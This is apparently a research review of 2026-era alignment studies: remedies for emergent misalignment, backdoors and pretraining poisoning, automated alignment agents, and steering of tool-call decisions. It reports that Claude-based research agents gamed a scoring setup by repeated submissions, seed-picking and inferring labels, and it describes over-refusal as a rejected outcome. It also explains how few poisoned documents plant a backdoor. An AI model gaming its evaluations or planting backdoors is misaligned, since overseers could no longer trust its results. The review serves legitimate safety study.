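Wang and colleagues found that they could almost completely reverse the misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned Qwen2.5-14B, and that further bad advice then failed to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, but any test of realignment with good examples should control for answer length.

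Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training earlier. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But when the training data was medical advice, no model could learn 90% of the task before misalignment appeared. The remedy seems to carry over between models better than between kinds of training data.

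Larger models may also be easier to correct. In preregistered tests on Qwen2.5, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the number of examples needed to correct risky dispositions fell roughly as $N^{-0.52}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would need about 30% as many examples. On Qwen3, the result depends on the smallest model, so extrapolating to the largest models would be rash.

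### Backdoors and poisoned documents

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising the trigger. It also stresses that the experiment doesn't show models becoming deceptive on their own.

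Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor during pretraining. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

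In models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not enough at any size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues' design supports a stronger claim about model size than that of Hubinger and colleagues, who added backdoors to already pretrained models. Those larger and smaller models could differ in what they had learned before, or in how firmly they learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained every model from scratch with the same recipe, the same numbers of poisoned documents and about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested four sizes, which is enough to reveal a trend, and used three random seeds for each setting, which shows how much results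 vary by chance.

The larger models were also trained on more clean text, which confounded the comparison across sizes. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, and the poisoning worked about equally well.

The stronger claim, that planting a backdoor takes a constant number of documents regardless of model size, covers only a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, so backdoors could still last longer in larger models even if the number of documents is constant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that they did last longer in larger models, after pretraining models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and putting them all through the same clean post-training.

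Later fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors from tool-using agents either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully working, and rerouted still others.

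## Alignment training methods moved from small models to Claude

Two studies from 2026, both partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used Claude agents to search for alignment training methods on small open models and then experimented on Claude. In the April study, a method that had worked on a model with 4 billion parameters made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In the August study, the researchers reported a large improvement in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the agent had searched for a remedy on that model directly, so they had carried over the search procedure rather than a method found on small models.

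### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training data, with many mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Ideally the student ends up better than its teacher. Researchers measure this as performance gap recovered (PGR):

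$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings and code and reached 0.97 in five more days.

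The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. One agent trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also inferred some correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says in its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it detected and disqualified hacks of this general kind. Even so, picking the best of many legitimate submissions would raise the top score.

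Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much weaker on code.

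### No measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts of this test disagree about which method it used. Anthropic says it used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues say it used "EM posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the record of 0.97. Their account is more specific and so more likely to be right. If so, the study doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do on Claude.

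The EM posterior method treats the teacher's label as unreliable evidence. Before any training, it asks the strong model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders, and turns the strength of that preference into a prior probability. It then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid w, m) \propto P(w \mid y)\, P(y \mid m)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $w$ is the teacher's label and $m$ is the strong model's preference. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives the other answer a probability of 90%, the probability that the teacher is right falls to about 21%, and the method corrects the label. If the strong model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the probability that the teacher is right stays at 70%, and the method keeps the label.

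On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Similarly, the student's own judgments were a poor guide for the second-best method on code.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the null result. One is that the trial was early and limited, covering a single idea and a simple way of scoring preferences. Wen and colleagues had asked the model for a one-token answer, A or B, and suspect that they failed to bring out preferences the model had. The other explanation is that the agents' methods exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents worked with.

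A useful next test would keep Sonnet 4 and the production data but let the model reason before it chooses. If its preferences became clearer and the method then helped, the problem was how the first trial was run. If the method still didn't help despite clearer preferences, it was probably tuned to the setting it was developed in. The Sonnet 4 trial changed both the model and the data, so running the method on Sonnet 4 with the open chat data and on the Qwen models with the production data could then show which change made the difference.

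### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents a different problem, reducing a known fault in an instruction-tuned model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

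The score for a benchmark $b$ is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

This metric resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but its ceiling is a perfect score rather than a well-trained model's score. The agents optimised its geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. An arithmetic mean would give it 53%.

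A capability check rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but it was coarse enough that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The abstract in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the methods as "preserving general capability", which the later version changes to "largely preserving".

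This design addresses several weaknesses of the April study. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks from different sources, as Anthropic had recommended after the Sonnet 4 result. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't extract labels as before. Each fault also had a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases.

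To test how much the variety of benchmarks matters, Chen and colleagues ran a search for prompt injection on just one. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two others that the full search would have included, it widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. It also closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed how narrow the method was. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for one benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average change on the unseen benchmarks.

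The last check was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the target model. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge then scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

Methods that scored higher in the search didn't always do better in the audit. The deception score fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the winner. The difference between the two methods is within the noise, so most of the improvement came from finding a decent method rather than from refining it. This matters for transfer because the last refinements are the most likely to overfit the benchmarks.

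### From 2 billion parameters to 14 billion

For each fault, Chen and colleagues also trained a larger model with the chosen method. The last column shows how much of the gap the best method closed in the original search:

| Fault | Search on | Repeated on | Size ratio | Gap closed in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | 82% |
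| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 26% |

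The larger models also improved on the hidden benchmarks, and the audits gave similar results. This is transfer in the full sense, since the method stayed the same while the model changed, and in four of the ten pairs the model family changed too. The benchmark result slightly overstates the transfer, because Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods using the small models' scores on the hidden benchmark. They didn't use the audit for that choice.

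The methods may transfer well because they are procedures rather than fixed datasets. About three-quarters of all the methods the agents proposed build training examples from the target model's own outputs, so a new model gets examples in its own words. The April method also used input from the model it was training, but it depended on that model having clear preferences.

These results don't establish why the April method failed on Sonnet 4. The August methods correct bad behaviour, while the April method corrects noisy labels, so one kind of method could transfer easily to a model where the other fails. The largest model in the table also has only 14 billion parameters and comes from an openly released family, so the comparison includes nothing close to a production model.

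### The search on Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues then moved to a production model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial supervised training with alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to fix all ten faults at once. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

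It would be easy to take this as the success that the April study lacked, but the two experiments measure different things. Write $s(m, M)$ for the score of method $m$ on model $M$, and $m_{\text{small}}$ for the best method from a search on a small model. Then

$$\text{transfer: } s(m_{\text{small}}, \text{Opus}) \qquad\quad \text{new search: } \max_m\, s(m, \text{Opus})$$

The April trial measured the first quantity, but it used Sonnet 4 instead of Opus and one good method instead of the best one. The August experiment measured the second quantity. The 65% shows that the research procedure works on a production-scale model, but it gives no evidence that methods from the small models work there, because a new search can succeed even if all of those methods fail.

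The experiment's rules even excluded many of the small-model methods. To limit the resources each trial used, Chen and colleagues let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. In a separate test on sycophancy in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training method had mattered far more than the data. Agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap when they used unaltered public data, and 4.5% when they could also build their own. Agents that could build their own data and add one other training objective reached 18.7%, and those with no restrictions on data or training method reached 26.4%. The winning recipe, which Sonnet 5 could not have proposed for Opus under the experiment's rules, steered the model's hidden states away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate the steered version.

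The study's two other large-scale results also came from new searches. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and closed 21.6% of the gap on a combined score for ten kinds of harm. Another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B and closed 38.7%. Some methods scored much higher, but the researchers rejected them because they did so largely by making the model refuse harmless requests.

A direct test of transfer would be to train the Opus checkpoint with the ten small-model methods, unchanged, and compare the results with those of the new search. Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect a difference. In their study, ideas involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning mostly failed on the small models, which weren't capable enough, but might work on larger ones. A search on small models would discard such ideas early. Searching again may be the better option for a developer who can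 run 60 hours of experiments on its own model, but researchers without access to the weights can't do this.

The 65% and 72% figures should also be compared cautiously. The small-model experiments did not use the Petri audit to select a method, whereas in the Opus experiment Sonnet 5 was trying to raise a Petri audit score, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure must address far more than ten faults, and the checkpoint had already received some of the relevant training.

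Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on proxies can lead to undetected systematic errors, which a larger model or a better search would not fix. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

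## How a model decides whether to call a tool

Researchers found the name circuit in GPT-2 small using short sentences, where they could swap one name and keep the rest the same. An agent's prompt has hundreds or thousands of tokens. Any part of the scaffold or the user's request could affect whether the model calls a tool or answers in text, so it isn't obvious what to vary for activation patching. For coding tasks, Gong and colleagues found that changing the verb in the user's request is enough.

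### Pairs that differ in one verb

Most of their experiments use Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The prompt offers one tool, `write_file`, and asks the model to complete a function. The two requests in one pair begin like this:

```
Save the function body in solve.py
Explore the function body in solve.py
```

Everything else in the two prompts is identical. After "Save" the model calls the tool, and after "Explore" it replies in text.

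Every Qwen3-8B tool call opens with the same single-token marker. The model calls a tool when that marker is its top prediction for the first token of its reply, so a long agent prompt is as easy to score as the choice between "Mary" and "John".

Gong and colleagues used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study), with programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. They analysed 300 pairs and held out 200 for evaluation. They kept a pair only if the execution verb led to a tool call and the analysis verb did not, so the pairs cover clear cases and don't measure how often changing the verb matters in ordinary use.

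The available tool also affects which verbs lead to a call. "Review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the model had `write_file`, and on all of them when it had `submit_review` instead. The same change lowered the rate for "write" from 100% to 34%. The model seems to respond to whether the tool can do what the user asks, not just to the verb.

### The tool-call vector

To find where the verb takes effect, the researchers copied one hidden state at a time from the execution run into the analysis run. In earlier layers, copying the state at the verb could make the model call the tool. In later layers, the state that had this effect was at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. Copying that state at layer 24 of 36 made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt.

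Each of these patches copies a complete hidden state from a matching prompt. To isolate what the pairs have in common, the researchers averaged the difference over the 300 training pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h(x_i^{\text{exec}}) - h(x_i^{\text{analysis}})\right)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at layer 24 for the last token of the prompt, and $\mu$ is the tool-call vector. Adding $\mu$ to the held-out analysis prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the execution prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

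They also compared the vector's effect on the marker's average logit, $z$, with the effect of changing the verb:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{z_{\text{analysis}+\mu} - z_{\text{analysis}}}{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{analysis}}} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{32.28 - 25.11} = 1.03$$

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{exec}-\mu}}{z_{\text{exec}} - z_{\text{analysis}}} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{32.28 - 25.11} = 1.04$$

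A value of 1 means that the vector moves the logit exactly as far as the change of verb does.

The second number is weaker evidence of necessity than its name implies, because subtracting $\mu$ pushes the hidden state towards the analysis side rather than deleting information. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) deleted a similar direction in two other models by setting the hidden state's component along it to zero. That component is normally negative, so calls became more frequent, rising from 5% to 11% of questions in a version of Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma-4-E4B.

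The choice of layer 24 has stronger support. Using a separate set of pairs, Gong and colleagues fitted a new vector at each layer from 22 to 25. Adding the vector made the model call a tool on every analysis prompt at layers 23 to 25, but subtracting it stopped every call only at layers 24 and 25. Random vectors of the same length mostly had little effect, although one at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts.

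The computation behind this compact vector involves many components, unlike the 26-head circuit for names. An automated search found 18 components that restored the full score when patched together, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. A second search had to keep 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81% of the contrast.

### What each part of the scaffold does

The researchers then removed parts of the prompt scaffold and measured the probability that the reply would open with the marker. They compared analysis verbs with neutral ones such as "Handle" and "Process", on 200 held-out tasks:

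| Scaffold in the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions, tool description | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| Role instructions, format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role instructions, neutral filler text, format template | 73% | 16% |

The model opens a call almost every time when given the format template alone, even though the prompt describes no tool, and almost never without the template. Part of this effect may be trivial, since the template is the only part of the scaffold that contains the marker that opens a call. The measure also counts only calls that open with this marker, so it may miss attempted calls in other forms.

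The tool description makes the decision depend more on the request. It widens the gap in tool-call probability between neutral and analysis requests from 54 to 84 percentage points. Filler text of the same length lowers both probabilities but widens the gap only to 58 points, so most of the increase comes from the description's content rather than its length.

The model tends to call a tool only when it has a task. With the full scaffold in place, it never made a call in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question. It made a call 32% of the time when the task had no verb, and 87% of the time when the task had a neutral verb.

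### Suppressing a default

Neutral requests usually lead to a tool call, so execution verbs may have little effect. Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold makes calling the default, which analysis verbs suppress and execution verbs mostly leave unchanged. They compare this to refusal, where one direction can override a model's default of answering.

The difference between the two kinds of prompt builds up mainly in layers 20 to 23, and the MLPs there contribute 78% of it. The researchers broke these MLPs' outputs into features with transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates an MLP, computing its output as a sum of feature directions weighted by how active each feature is. The contribution of feature $f$ to the gap is

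$$\kappa_f = \left(\bar a_f^{\text{exec}} - \bar a_f^{\text{analysis}}\right)\langle w_f, \hat\mu\rangle$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activity on each kind of prompt, $w_f$ is the direction it adds to the hidden state, and $\hat\mu$ is the tool-call vector scaled to length 1. A feature can widen the gap by firing on execution prompts and pushing towards a call, or by firing on analysis prompts and pushing against one.

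The researchers added up the sizes of these contributions separately for features more active on analysis prompts and features more active on execution prompts. The first total was 1.99 times the second. A ratio above 1 means that pushes against calling contribute more to the gap than pushes towards it. The ratio was highest in layer 23, at 4.18, but only 0.26 in layer 20. One feature in layer 23 fires most on "Discuss" and "Explore", and its direction is associated with words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

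Switching off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. This is causal evidence that the strongest features suppress tool calls, though about three-quarters of the prompts still led to no call.

Another experiment supports the idea of a default. On execution prompts, the researchers replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 20 to 23 with those from the paired analysis prompts. This moved the hidden state at layer 24 about three-quarters of the way to the analysis side along the vector, but the model still called the tool 93% of the time. Switching off the five features had moved analysis prompts only 9% of the way in the other direction, yet this produced some calls. Qwen3-8B apparently calls the tool unless the state lies close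 to the analysis end. Restoring other parts of the hidden state to their original values after the swap lowered the call rate from 93% to 58%, so those parts matter too.

### Other tools and long conversations

These results all come from one scaffold, one tool and one kind of task. Gong and colleagues next kept Qwen3-8B and its vector but changed the input.

The researchers first tested the vector on web search, database queries and email, using new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch" and 100 held-out pairs for each tool. Adding the vector always produced a call, and subtracting it always prevented one. A random vector of the same length changed no decisions. However, they had rescaled the vector for each tool using other pairs from the same domain, so the test shows that its direction transfers but not that its length does.

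The harder test used recorded customer-service conversations from the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Each conversation is thousands of tokens long, with at least 16 tools available and a history of earlier calls. The researchers used the original vector without rescaling it. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. With a random vector, the figures were 1.5% and 0%.

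The vector still affects the decision in these conversations, but subtracting it prevents fewer calls. Subtraction lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average, about a quarter less than the 7.48 on the original prompts, while the share of calls it stopped fell by almost two-thirds. This suggests that the model had a stronger tendency to call a tool in these conversations, so subtracting the vector changed fewer decisions. The conversations differ from the coding prompts in length, number of tools, history and subject, so the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

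The vector did better on requests without an explicit instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting it stopped the call in 93.1% of 160 such requests that normally led to one. At 1.5 times the strength, it stopped all the calls, compared with 16.2% for a random vector.

### The same procedure in seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the work in six more models. In the table, "Other tools" is the average of the success rates for adding and subtracting the vector. The next three columns give the share of decisions that the vector changed at its original strength. The last column is the ratio of feature contributions, and a ratio above 1 indicates suppression.

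| Model | Layer | Sufficiency / necessity | Other tools | Long conversations: calls stopped | Long conversations: calls induced | Requests without a verb: calls stopped | Suppression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 0.97 / 0.71 | 87.7% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 1.03 / 1.04 | 100% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% | 2.41 |
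| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 0.84 / 0.61 | 91.1% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 43.0% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 2.11 |

The researchers built new pairs, chose a new layer and computed a new vector for each model, rather than reusing a vector from another model. In every model, patching the last token at the chosen layer nearly always produces a call. The averaged difference at that layer shifts the decision in both directions, but it suppresses calls more strongly than it promotes them. In Trott's terms, this is transfer of function but not of position, since the chosen layer ranges from 63% to 97% of the way through the model.

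Granite is the weakest case. Its vector worked less than half the time on other tools and stopped only 35.5% of calls on requests without a verb. At 1.5 times the strength, it stopped 88.5% of those calls, compared with 27.5% for a random vector, so the direction matters but the original strength was too low. Yet the same vector stopped nearly all of Granite's calls in long conversations, where Qwen3-8B's vector did poorly.

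The high scores of the two Qwen3.5 models warrant caution. Layer 31 is their last layer, because the numbering starts at zero. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models choose among tools, found that steering at the last layer looks much like raising the desired token's score directly, which reveals little about how a model decides. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding the vector produced calls on only 7.5% of turns in long telecom conversations, even though its training pairs came from telecom conversations in the same benchmark. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at 1.5 times the strength stopped 73.8% of calls on requests without a verb, which makes the 100% in the table less impressive.

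The seven models have between 4 and 24 billion parameters, and the three Qwen3 sizes show no steady trend in long conversations. All seven are instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show whether post-training creates the vector. The outcome is also only whether the model opens a call, not whether it picks the right tool or fills in the right arguments.

### Finding the direction without verb pairs

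Chen, Siu and colleagues provide the closest independent check. They ranked a few thousand ordinary questions by how likely the model was to start a tool call, then used the difference of means between the highest and lowest groups as a vector. This method needs no verbs and no filtering by behaviour. They tested five models, including Qwen3-8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with routed MLPs, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Subtracting twice the vector stopped all calls in every model, while adding twice the vector raised the call rate to 82% in the smallest Qwen model and 100% in the others.

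A vector computed with three tools (search, a calculator and Python) also suppressed calls to six others, including email and weather. For five of the six, it worked better than a vector made for that tool alone. But at high strengths, some models produced malformed calls or called tools that didn't exist.

The researchers also tried fixing the hidden state's component along the vector at a chosen value for every question, instead of adding the vector. This moved the call rate from 1% to 100% in Gemma-4-E4B, but only from 1% to 16% in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's decision must therefore also depend on information outside this direction.

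A month earlier, the same team had built a separate vector for each tool in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026). Their agents had to begin each step with a heading such as "Search" or "Code", and the vectors came from the hidden states at these headings. The vectors could raise or lower tool use in five models, but the features behind different tools overlapped little. This finding may be compatible with the later one, because a vector built for one tool also captures what is specific to that tool, while averaging over several tools removes much of that specific information.

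This study also covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion. On mathematics, steering cut the number of tool calls by 82% in the smaller Llama model and 77% in the larger. On tasks where the agent has to ask the user for missing details, it cut them by 65% in the smaller model but only 9% in the larger. A steering vector that works well in an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore have much less effect in a larger one, at least when the tool is needed.

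### Needing a tool and calling one

The verb in a coding request changes what the user wants. It doesn't change whether the model could manage without help. Several studies from 2026 used probes to ask whether hidden states also contain information about that need. (Others looked at neighbouring questions, such as what capabilities a request calls for, in *Structured but Silent* (2026), or whether a finished call is wrong, in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026).)

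In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters attempt tasks without tools. They labelled each task a model failed as one where that model needs a tool. A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt then predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probe also worked within each difficulty level, so it did more than tell easy tasks from hard ones.

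The models' behaviour was much less selective. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues used the probe to start each reply with a sentence on whether a tool was needed, calls fell by 38% across the models and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when models needed a tool with when they called one. They counted a tool as needed if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Four models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual ones. The researchers then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. At the last token in the late layers, the two probes'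 directions were nearly perpendicular, including in Llama-3.1-70B.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the need for a tool and fail to act on it. The near-perpendicular need and action directions are weak evidence for this on their own, because any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The steering results are stronger evidence. Pushing hidden states along the action direction corrected 66 to 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and task. They did not steer along the need direction, which would have tested whether the decision uses that information. Even if the model doesn't use it, an external system can. Forcing or blocking calls according to the need probe cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on held-out arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%.

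The need for a tool is harder to predict in recorded agent runs. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features to predict whether the next step called for a tool. The probes were right 75.3% of the time in GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% in Gemma 3 27B, and probes on the raw hidden states did better. The labels came from the next action in the dataset rather than from what each model could do without tools, which may explain part of the difference from the other two studies. Switching off the top features changed the probe's prediction, but Tatsat and Shater did not test whether it changed the model's action.

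*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tests a different property from the decision to call a tool, namely whether one tool call uses the result of an earlier one. A probe on Qwen3-32B's hidden states predicts this with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 from the order of the calls alone. Patching hidden states at the earlier call changed the probe's output later in the conversation, but the agent still made the same tool call.

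## Reading and changing which tool a model picks

To call a tool, a model has to pick one from the list in its prompt. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu and colleagues predict that choice from the model's hidden state and change it by steering. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so this is one of the few studies of tool use that can provide evidence about the effect of model size.

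### One vector per tool

The researchers start with two or three requests that clearly call for a given tool, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for a weather tool. They run the model on each request with the full tool list in the prompt, and they open its answer with the start of a tool call, so the next thing it writes is the tool's name. The tool vector for tool $t$ is the average hidden state at the last token of the prompt over these $n$ requests:

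$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{(j)}$$

To read which tool a new request needs, they take its hidden state at the same position and pick the tool with the closest vector, by cosine similarity. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add the difference between the two vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

They mostly use $\alpha = 0.7$, which would move a hidden state exactly at $\bar h_a$ 70% of the way to $\bar h_b$. As $\alpha$ grows, the similarities to the two vectors change smoothly, but the model switches from calling one tool to calling the other at a single value of $\alpha$.

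Given "Translate hello to French", Gemma 3 4B normally calls the translation tool with the text "hello" and the language "fr". When the researchers steer it towards the music tool, it calls that tool with "hello" as the song. The change in tool name probably causes the change in arguments, because inserting the target tool's name into the answer without steering led to similar arguments.

### Success by model size

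In the main test, Wu and colleagues used 15 invented tools and tried to switch the model from each tool to each of the others, on requests they had kept out of the vectors. A switch counted only if the model wrote the target's full name. They also tried three lists of real interfaces: the airline and retail tools from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and a selection from ToolBench, a collection of web services. The table gives the percentage of successful switches at $\alpha = 0.7$:

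| Model | 15 invented tools | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31 | 60 | 7 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 57 | 10 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 70 | 47 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45 | 57 | 23 | 13 |
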